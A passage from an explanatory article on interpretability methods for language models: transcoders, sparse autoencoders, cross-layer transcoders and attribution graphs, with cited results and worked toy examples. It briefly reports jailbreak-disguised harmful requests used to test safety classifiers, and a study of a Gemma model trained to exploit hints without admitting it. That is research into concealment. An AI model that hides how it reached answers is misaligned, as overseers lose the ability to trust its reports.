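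Dunefsky and colleagues then revisited a circuit that other researchers had studied in neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small favours two-digit endings above 37. They kept the *k* transcoder features in layer 10 whose activations varied most over such prompts, and zeroed the rest. Up to *k* = 23, this preserved more of the behaviour than keeping the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance until they removed it. Even the whole transcoder did worse than the original layer. They also picked the neurons by variance, a cruder method than the gradient scores that Arora and colleagues later used to find small neuron circuits, so the comparison may understate how well neurons can perform.

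### Transcoder quality by 2026

Transcoders are now available for much larger models. Google DeepMind (2025) released autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Many of these transcoders have a skip connection, a matrix that maps the layer's input directly to its output. This matrix handles the linear part of the layer's behavior, and McDougall and colleagues found that it lowers the error for a given number of active features.

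Nobody knows the true units of a model like Gemma, so *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) introduces a small language model in which they are known. Each of its five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active contribute at each token. Training under this restriction made the neurons much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model. The researchers then trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time.

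The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the autoencoder. The average cosine similarity between each true neuron's output direction and that of the closest learned feature was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder still did better when the researchers varied the sparsity and the training method.

This is good evidence that transcoders are better than autoencoders at finding a layer's own units. It also shows that a small output error proves little about whether a transcoder has found them. The transcoder had the right form, size and sparsity to copy the layer exactly, and it reproduced the output almost perfectly. Yet a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees between a true neuron and its closest match.

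Replacing many layers at once gives a rougher copy. When Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLP layers of their image generator without adding the errors back, the images kept their composition and style but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges. It is easier to model only the difference between a language model and a version of it trained to reason. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* reports that its adapters matched the reasoning model in answer length and, for the larger of two model pairs, came close to it in accuracy.

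### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error is the part of the layer's output that the features don't account for. At Level 2, a researcher knows which layer the error belongs to but nothing about what it does.

Some of the error consists of features that the dictionary is too small to hold, since wider dictionaries find features that narrower ones miss. But adding features may not remove all of the error. Gao and colleagues modelled how it falls as an autoencoder grows, and their formula fitted much better when it included a constant amount of error that remains at any size. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, which would be much harder for features to capture.

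In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. When they passed the stream through the autoencoder, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of its pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the older metric, which uses zero ablation as the baseline, because zeroing the whole stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says that mapping all the concepts in such a model might take billions or trillions of features.

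The 10% figure comes from a harsh test, because everything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream has to pass through the dictionary. Replacing one MLP layer's output leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. Consistent with this, McDougall and colleagues found that autoencoders raised the loss more on the residual stream than on MLP or attention outputs. Errors can also compound when many layers are replaced.

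A smaller reconstruction error doesn't always make the model's predictions more accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski added extra terms to their neuron-based replacements, which brought the layer's output closer to the original but left the KL divergence of the predictions unchanged. They conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce doesn't affect behaviour. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their dictionaries partly on the model's final predictions, which loosens the tie to the layer and moves the method towards Level 3.

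### Feature splitting

Adding features lowers the error, but it also changes which features make up the explanation. In feature splitting, a narrow dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a wider one has separate features for poodles, terriers and other breeds. In a related problem called absorption, the general feature remains but is inactive wherever a more specific one is active. A "dog" feature might then respond to every breed except poodles, even if the model treats poodles like any other dog.

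The loss can favour specific features even when the model doesn't use them. Suppose a text has two unrelated properties, each with a strength of 1, in directions at right angles. Two separate features reconstruct them with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for the combination points halfway between the two directions and needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is 1.41λ. If the penalty counts active features instead, using the single feature halves it. A large enough dictionary therefore lowers its loss by giving common combinations their own features.

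Adding features without limit removes the structure altogether. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a direction for each possible activation.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that transcoders represent addition with features for single cases, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 giving an answer that ends in 5. Covering every pair of last digits this way takes 100 cases. Other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation can add any pair, a general rule that the transcoder's separate cases miss even though they give the right answers.

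One alternative to transcoders replaces an MLP layer with a set of matrices, only a few of which are active on any input. Each matrix can transform many different features in the same way, so the replacement doesn't need a separate unit for each feature. On one layer of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these replacements had a lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The results are preliminary, and the researchers had trouble working out what individual matrices do.

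Splitting makes tracing harder because one operation in the layer appears as many units, none of which matches it. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* reports cases in which splitting kept autoencoders from finding the direction that mattered to the computation.

A second training run also finds a smaller share of the same features when the dictionary is wider. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a 32,000-feature transcoder from a different random start, 9,800 features reappeared and made up 29.6% of all feature activity. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared and made up 13.7%.

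In one of their two training setups, many features that didn't resemble neurons had barely moved from their random starting directions. When the researchers started the encoders at neuron directions instead, the share that stayed aligned with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. Many different dictionaries evidently fit the layer about equally well, and the starting point largely determines which one training produces. Starting at neuron directions is a simple way to get one that is easier to trace.

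### Why case A comes out as two features

Each transcoder has to match its own layer, so case A needs two features. If the layer 1 feature wrote all of ReLU(*x*) instead of its 60% share, it would be off by 2 at *x* = 5, giving a squared error of 4. The two features read from the same direction and write to the same direction, but nothing marks them as parts of one unit.

The connections between the features are still correct. If the direction that holds *x* and the output direction are at right angles, the dot product of the layer 1 feature's decoder and the layer 2 feature's encoder is zero, so the circuit shows no link. In case B, the first feature writes *m* along the direction that the second one reads, so the dot product is 1 and the circuit shows the link. Separate transcoders therefore distinguish layers that work in parallel from layers that work in sequence.

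The result can differ when layer 2 amplifies layer 1's output by reading it and adding two thirds as much. Because layer 2 only rescales its input here, a skip connection can reproduce everything it does, leaving one feature in layer 1 and none in layer 2.

When McDougall and colleagues combined single-layer dictionaries to initialize a multi-layer one, they found that features on different layers often stood for roughly the same concept. To remove these duplicates, they compared each feature's decoder with the encoders of features in later layers. That comparison finds later features that read what an earlier one wrote, so it would miss the two transcoder features in case A. Finding those would require comparing encoders with encoders and decoders with decoders.

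### A transcoder that memorises a point

The description in Case A is awkward, but the mechanism is real. Olah built a toy example of a worse problem, in which a transcoder learns a mechanism that the original network doesn't have.

The network to be explained computes the absolute value of each input coordinate *x*ᵢ exactly by adding the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(*x*ᵢ) and ReLU(−*x*ᵢ), as network A does in the section on saliency maps.

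In the training data, each coordinate is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. On these data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the right features, one for each neuron.

Olah then made a single point, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, as 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

*p* · ReLU(λ *p*·*x* − *b*),

where λ is a scale and *b* a threshold. It is active at *p*, and it writes *p*. The features for the first three coordinates had also rotated so that they were inactive at *p*. The network gives *p* no special treatment, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

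This memorisation happens only if the training data contains a repeated point and the loss rewards sparsity. The correct account of *p* uses three active features and the memorised account uses one, so memorising *p* saves two features each time it appears. When Olah varied how often the point was repeated and how strongly the loss rewarded sparsity, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

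The output at *p* is right either way, so the problem shows up in a small change to the input but not in the reconstruction error. With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, the extra feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 at *p*. Raising the first coordinate from 1 to 1.1 raises the activation to 1.1, and the feature then writes 1.1 to all three coordinates, while the real network changes only the first.

### Matching the Jacobian

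Such changes suggest a remedy. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output changes for a small change in each input. At *p*, the first three rows and columns of the network's Jacobian have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The memorised feature fills all nine entries with ones. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference,

‖*J*_MLP − *J*_TC‖²,

which sums the squares of all the entries. Six entries are off by 1, so the penalty at *p* is 6.

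Computing the full Jacobian for every training example would take an enormous amount of compute, because a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a Jacobian with almost 17 million entries. Olah instead multiplied both Jacobians by a random vector and compared the results. This gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant, and takes little compute. In the toy model, it removed the memorised feature, though the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

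A transcoder can change its Jacobian with almost no increase in the usual sparsity penalty, because that penalty depends on the size of a feature's activation, while the Jacobian depends on the feature's slope. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(100*x* − 99.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at *x* = 1 but a slope of 100 there. Olah saw transcoders do this, and found that a penalty closer to a count of active features helped a good deal. He suggests that one could also penalise each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

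Olah doesn't think a transcoder should match a real model's Jacobian perfectly. If a feature is in superposition across ten neurons, the Jacobian contains one strong effect for that feature and perhaps nine weak ones for the other things those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched all ten effects would reproduce interference. Olah asks readers to treat the note like a colleague's early experiments shared at a lab meeting, with low confidence in all its claims.

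He also offers a reason to worry less. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same list in different ways, but if their memory has to match after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Similarly, each transcoder has to predict its layer's actual output using only one nonlinear step. In case B, this rules out an explanation that skips *m*, because the transcoder for layer 1 has to output *m*. This check doesn't catch the memorised feature, because that feature operates within a single step.

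### Jacobians of real transcoders

Transcoders of real language models match the Jacobian poorly. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared transcoders of different sizes on an 18-layer model and found that larger ones matched it less well. Their matrix-based alternative matched it better and more consistently.

In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's. A low score is partly expected, because a transcoder with few active features can reproduce only a few of the layer's effects at a time. If a layer had 1,000 equally strong independent effects, a transcoder with ten active features could score at most √(10/1,000), or 0.1. But keeping only the layer's most active neurons, which requires no training, is subject to the same limit, and in late layers this matched the layer's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder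 did.

Nearly all of the 0.3 came from features that were close copies of single neurons. The other features together reached only about 0.05. Similarly, when Llama 3.1 8B did addition, removing the neuron-like features' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had strong effects. So the transcoder features that a researcher can most safely trace back to the layer are largely those already available at Level 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small changes to the input in most of their models, which leaves open how the other features behave under larger interventions.

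### Whether the features are useful

Another way to judge features is to see whether they help with a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a test. The task was to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen.

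They expected autoencoder features to have an advantage here, since a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to latch on to accidents of the training data. It turned out the other way:

- An ordinary linear classifier on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data.
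- With about 20 features, a classifier did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A linear classifier trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations. So some of the information about harmful intent was in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the features leave out.

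The features did help in one way, by exposing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as endings in brackets, which the researchers then removed. Smith and colleagues note that this cleaning may have helped the ordinary classifiers too, and so made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders.

The researchers gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, and said that related methods, including transcoders, were also unlikely to transform the field soon. They still recommended autoencoders for exploring puzzling behaviour. They could not say why the features had failed. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the autoencoder might be working as intended.

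Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in parallel work, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Simpler methods did about as well even where autoencoders looked promising, such as spotting accidental patterns in data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team criticised the field for relying on measures like reconstruction error instead of performance on useful tasks, but thought it reasonable to keep pursuing more ambitious versions of the idea.

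AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) cites the DeepMind result in arguing more broadly that large models are too complex for a short mechanistic account, and that any compressed explanation will lose the rare cases where the risks often lie. The GPT-4 autoencoder's large error fits that worry. But the harmful-request test is weak evidence of whether a transcoder computes what its layer computes, because it used autoencoders and measured only what information their features held.

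Google DeepMind kept working on the tools and released its Gemma 3 dictionaries nine months later. In the release, McDougall and colleagues write that they are more excited about debugging strange behaviour and tracing circuits at scale than about new autoencoder designs. They included dictionaries that span several layers, which can represent case A with one feature.

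## Replacing many layers together: cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder is one dictionary that covers all of a model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, like an ordinary transcoder feature, but it can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published a method that replaces the MLPs with these features and draws an attribution graph of how they lead to the model's next token. Gauderis and colleagues use attribution graphs as their example of Level 3.

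### How one feature covers several layers

Let *x*_ℓ be the residual stream that the MLP in layer ℓ reads, and *y*_ℓ what that MLP writes. The activations of the features at layer ℓ are

*a*_ℓ = JumpReLU(*W*_enc,ℓ · *x*_ℓ),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The reconstruction of the MLP's output adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

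*ŷ*_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} *W*_dec,k→ℓ · *a*_k.

Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖*ŷ*_ℓ − *y*_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(*c* · ‖*d*_ℓ,i‖ · *a*_ℓ,i).

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over layers. In the sparsity penalty, *d*_ℓ,i is all the decoder vectors of feature *i* concatenated, and λ and *c* are constants. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, whatever its exact strength.

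In case A, layers 1 and 2 write 60% and 40% of ReLU(*x*). A single feature at layer 1 can read *x* and write 0.6 times its activation to layer 1 and 0.4 times to layer 2. At *x* = 5 it writes 3 and 2, matching both layers exactly. Its decoders have a combined length of √(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.72, so with *c* = 1 the penalty is λ · tanh(3.6), or about 1.00λ. Two separate features would have a penalty of λ(tanh 3 + tanh 2), or about 1.96λ. Training therefore favours the single feature, and its decoders still record the 60 to 40 split.

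The same feature fits the amplification case equally well, because each layer writes the same amounts in that case. Amplification may be common, because the residual stream of many models grows from layer to layer, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so a contribution of fixed size fades unless later layers keep boosting it. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each boost, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent all the boosts with one feature.

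The researchers trained dictionaries with 300,000 to 10 million features on a small 18-layer language model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5% and averaged 88 active features per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features.

### The replacement model

The replacement model keeps the original attention layers and replaces every MLP's output with its reconstruction. Later features are then computed from a residual stream that already contains errors from earlier reconstructions. With the largest dictionary, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same top next-token prediction as the original on 50% of the test prompts.

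The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes easier tokens. Even so, a replacement model that often predicts a different token is a weak basis for explaining the original model's predictions.

Per-layer transcoders agreed with the original model less often than cross-layer transcoders did. Ameisen and colleagues also compared both kinds of transcoder with the model's own neurons, after setting the neurons' weak activations to zero. The neurons did much worse on reconstruction and interpretability.

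### Making the copy exact on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model, which makes two further changes:

- It adds a fixed error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the reconstruction.
- It freezes the attention patterns, and the numbers by which each layer rescales the stream, at the values they have in the original model on that prompt.

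Every activation and output in the local replacement model matches the original exactly, but this would be true with any dictionary, however bad, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. Suppose an MLP outputs ReLU(*x*) and the dictionary gives 0.9 · ReLU(*x*). At *x* = 5, the feature contributes 4.5 and the error term adds the missing 0.5. If someone changes *x* to 2, the MLP outputs 2, but the error term stays at 0.5, so the local replacement model outputs 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function around one point and diverges further away.

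Freezing makes everything between two features linear. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so the researcher can calculate exactly how much one feature adds to another's input.

### The attribution graph

An attribution graph has a node for each input token, each active feature at each token, each error term and each likely next token. The weight of the edge from a feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

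*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*_s · Σ_ℓ *d*_{s→ℓ}ᵀ · *J*_{ℓ→t} · *e*_t.

Here *a*_s is the activation of *s*, *d*_{s→ℓ} is its decoder for layer ℓ, and *e*_t is the encoder of *t*. The sum runs from the layer of *s* to the layer before *t*. The matrix *J*_{ℓ→t} adds up all the frozen routes from layer ℓ to *t*. A route can stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads, each of which multiplies the signal by its attention weight and its value and output matrices. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

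If the case A feature is at *x* = 5 and a layer 3 feature reads the output direction at the same token, the edge between them has a weight of 5 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 5. Now suppose the layer 3 feature is at a later token, and one attention head copies the direction there unchanged with an attention weight of 0.5. If the head is in layer 3, the edge has a weight of 5 × (0.6 + 0.4) × 0.5 = 2.5. If the head is in layer 2, it runs before that layer's MLP, so it carries only layer 1's share, and the weight is 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5.

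With per-layer transcoders, each feature writes to one layer, so the sum has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler form for models that take both images and text.

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every weight and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If *M* is the resulting matrix, the influence along routes of every length is

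*M* + *M*² + *M*³ + … = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹ − *I*.

For example, if one feature supplies 40% of a second feature's input, and the second supplies half of the output's input, that route counts for 0.2. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer can rank as high as one that promotes it.

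Researchers then group similar features by hand. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of its features respond to "digital" in different contexts. All three feed the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one unit on this prompt. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

### Shorter paths than with per-layer transcoders

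The researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error terms. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that a researcher can trace back to the input tokens. If a fifth of the input is error at every step, completeness is 0.8 for a path of any length, but the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

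The table compares two dictionaries with 10 million features each. The path lengths come from a prompt about capital cities, and the scores come from a phrase typical of patent documents.

| | Average path length | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Completeness is almost the same, so the cross-layer transcoder's advantage here seems to come mostly from having fewer steps, not from smaller gaps at each step. A rough check, raising completeness to the power of path length, supports this, since 0.80^2.3 is about 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 is about 0.40. The match may be partly luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

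Explaining a computation in fewer steps with a cross-layer transcoder is an improvement only if the model also takes fewer steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model that takes more steps than the transcoder's explanation shows.

Sometimes error terms make up most of a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a message with scrambled capitalization and misspellings, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when the model gave its answer because something kept a feature inactive.

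### What the trace to the original model rests on

Gauderis and colleagues note that tying a Level 3 claim to a particular component requires an additional property of the model, such as the linearity of the residual stream. Because layers only add to the stream, a researcher can match each of a feature's output vectors to the MLP it stands in for. In case A, the researcher can tell that the feature accounts for 3 of what layer 1 writes and 2 of what layer 2 writes, but not which neurons are responsible or whether layer 2 reads *x* itself or amplifies what layer 1 wrote.

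This linearity is partly artificial. The residual stream is a sum, but attention patterns and normalization factors depend on its contents, and the edges are linear only because the researcher has frozen both at their values for one prompt. Researchers therefore need to test whether the graph describes the original model beyond that exact prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. In their graph for 36 + 59, one pathway in Haiku works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. When they replaced the activations of the "ends in 6" features with their negatives, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The pattern isn't exact. Doing the same to the "ends in 9" features gave 91, not the 92 that would match the last digit of 6 + 6.

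Intervening on a cross-layer feature can count its effect twice. In the amplification case at *x* = 5, removing layer 1's contribution of 3 also stops layer 2 from writing its 2. If the researcher also subtracts the feature's layer 2 contribution, the output falls to −2 instead of 0. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues compute the changed MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed over a chosen range of layers. When the range includes both layers, the output is 0 in both case A and the amplification case, so the researcher can't use this test to distinguish them.

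The researchers acknowledge that, with attention frozen, an intervention confirms the direct edges almost automatically. It mainly tests indirect effects, such as whether suppressing the "Digital" features lowers the score of "DAG" through the features in between. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first feature was 0.72.

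They then compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original by perturbing both in the same way and measuring how their activations changed. One layer after the perturbation, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew quickly over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at matching the direction of the changes and clearly worse at matching their size, even though they reconstruct ordinary activations better. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling causes the errors in size.

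I would therefore trust a graph more on neighbouring layers than on long chains. The successful case studies are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect. They also often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect.

Generalising from one prompt to all prompts is harder still because many of the dot products between decoders and encoders, which are the same on every prompt, link features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found such unused links even among the strongest millionth of all links. Weighting each link by how often and how strongly its two features are active together makes the results easier to read, but hides cases in which one feature keeps another inactive.

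### Why attention goes where it does

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows that information moved from one token to another but not why. It therefore misses the main step of induction. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only an edge from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is a step backwards from analyzing attention heads, and they found many prompts on which the omission makes the graphs essentially useless.

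Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. A head scores how much position *q* should attend to position *k* by computing *x*_qᵀ *W*_QK *x*_k, where *W*_QK combines its query and key matrices. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (*v*ᵢᵀ *W*_QK *v*ⱼ) + terms for biases and errors,

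where *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the activations at the two positions, and *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the features' directions. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers rank by size.

Kamath and colleagues also had to work out which heads carry each edge. Two transcoder features several layers apart can communicate through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer and the option of staying in the residual stream, there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible paths through five layers. They avoided this problem by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and transcoders had been used to keep them linear.

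In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that retrieved the name responded partly to any name and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in what these heads read at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. They had to suppress the features in 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. On a multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the options. The method explains the scores at each position, but it can't yet automatically identify which competing positions mattered.

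Other researchers replace the attention layers too. An early method, the multitoken transcoder from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, gives each feature its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues tried it and found that its errors built up over layers. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a larger set of sparse attention units to separate behaviours spread over several heads. He and colleagues used these units and transcoders to replace the attention and MLP layers in a two-layer model and recovered its induction circuit, though the model was too weak to show much else. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a much larger model, and lists the pairs of features that explain why each unit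 attends where it does.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) leaves the heads in place and splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead describes retraining a model until its attention is sparse. Accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in this model than in ordinary GPT-2, but the resulting graphs describe the retrained model rather than the original.

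### Between Level 2 and Level 3

Level 3 requires only that the whole model's output stay within a tolerance. A cross-layer transcoder's loss is stricter because it compares each MLP's output with its reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues hope that a transcoder trained this way is less likely to learn mechanisms that the original model doesn't use than one trained only to match the final output.

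The dictionary doesn't meet Level 2 either, because no set of its features represents a single MLP as a function of that MLP's input. In case A, the MLP in layer 2 reads *x* from the stream at layer 2, but the reconstruction of its output depends on the value of *x* at layer 1. On ordinary text, *x* has the same value at both layers. If a researcher changes *x* from 5 to 0 between the layers, the MLP writes 0, but the reconstruction is still 2.

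Treating all the MLPs as a single component doesn't solve this. Attention layers run between them, so the component's input would depend on its own output unless it included the attention layers too, and then it would contain nearly the whole model. I would place cross-layer transcoders between the two levels, since they match what each component writes on the training data but not what it computes. Researchers can also draw attribution graphs with per-layer transcoders or plain neurons, so using one doesn't imply a level.

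### Dictionaries trained on the final output

A purer example of Level 3 is a dictionary whose only target is the model's final output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted an autoencoder into a frozen model and trained it to minimise the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions, plus a sparsity penalty. They reasoned that ordinary autoencoders waste features on parts of the activations that hardly affect the output.

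They compared three dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, about halfway through the model.

| Trained to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Final output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Final output and activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output alone cut the number of active features by 60% for the same rise in loss. But it left later-layer activations much further from the originals than the ordinary autoencoder did, which suggests that the altered model computed similar predictions in a different way. The features also varied with the random initialization.

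Case B shows how this can happen. At *x* = 5, layer 1 writes *m* = 5 and layer 2 turns it into an output of 4. A dictionary between the layers could set *m* to 0 and write 4 directly to the output direction. Layer 2 would then add nothing, and the output would still be right. Training on later activations as well would penalise the missing *m*. In the experiment, this additional training reduced errors in later layers to about the level of the ordinary autoencoder and kept most of the reduction in features.

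A joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes a later test that replaced all of GPT-2's MLPs at once with per-layer transcoders fine-tuned partly on the final output. Fine-tuning reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 and hardly changed the reconstruction error, but the graphs' replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The copy predicted the model's output better, but the graphs did not show more of the path to that output.

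### Results on open models

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million features on the 9B version takes about 3,800 hours. Several groups have since built their own. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies the method to GPT-2, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing attribution graphs. Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's set of dictionaries for studying its Gemma 3 models, includes ready-made cross-layer transcoders. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used these to look for places where a Gemma 3 model they had trained to exploit hints without admitting it differed from the original.

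In a joint report, Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. Adding a skip connection to per-layer transcoders lowered their reconstruction error but did not clearly improve the graphs. The replications produced mostly sensible graphs, but these often had too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits. Each graph describes the computation for a single prompt, such as 57 + 39, so researchers have to compare many graphs to find how the model adds in general.

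Researchers have also applied attribution graphs to image models. Mazur and colleagues, who use per-layer transcoders, repeated their analysis on two more image generators. On one of them, SD3.5-medium, editing features chosen from the graph corrected the model's colour biases better than editing features chosen for being active together, but the edits still destroyed a third of the objects.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The transcoders captured 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers, and replaced the MLPs most successfully in later layers. For tokens that represent image patches, each layer's output came mainly from features at that same layer. Only the token that summarises the whole image drew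 heavily on features from many earlier layers.

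## How cross-layer features can skip steps the model takes

A cross-layer transcoder can describe case A with one feature because a feature that reads at one layer can also write to later layers. This also lets the transcoder produce a later layer's output without using anything the layers in between have computed. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that the causal description such features provide "likely differs" from that of the underlying model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a network built by hand, then looks for signs of it in two language models.

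### A network with two known steps

The researchers chose the weights of a small network so that it computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)

*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)

*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

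The second layer has one:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1).

All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to untangle.

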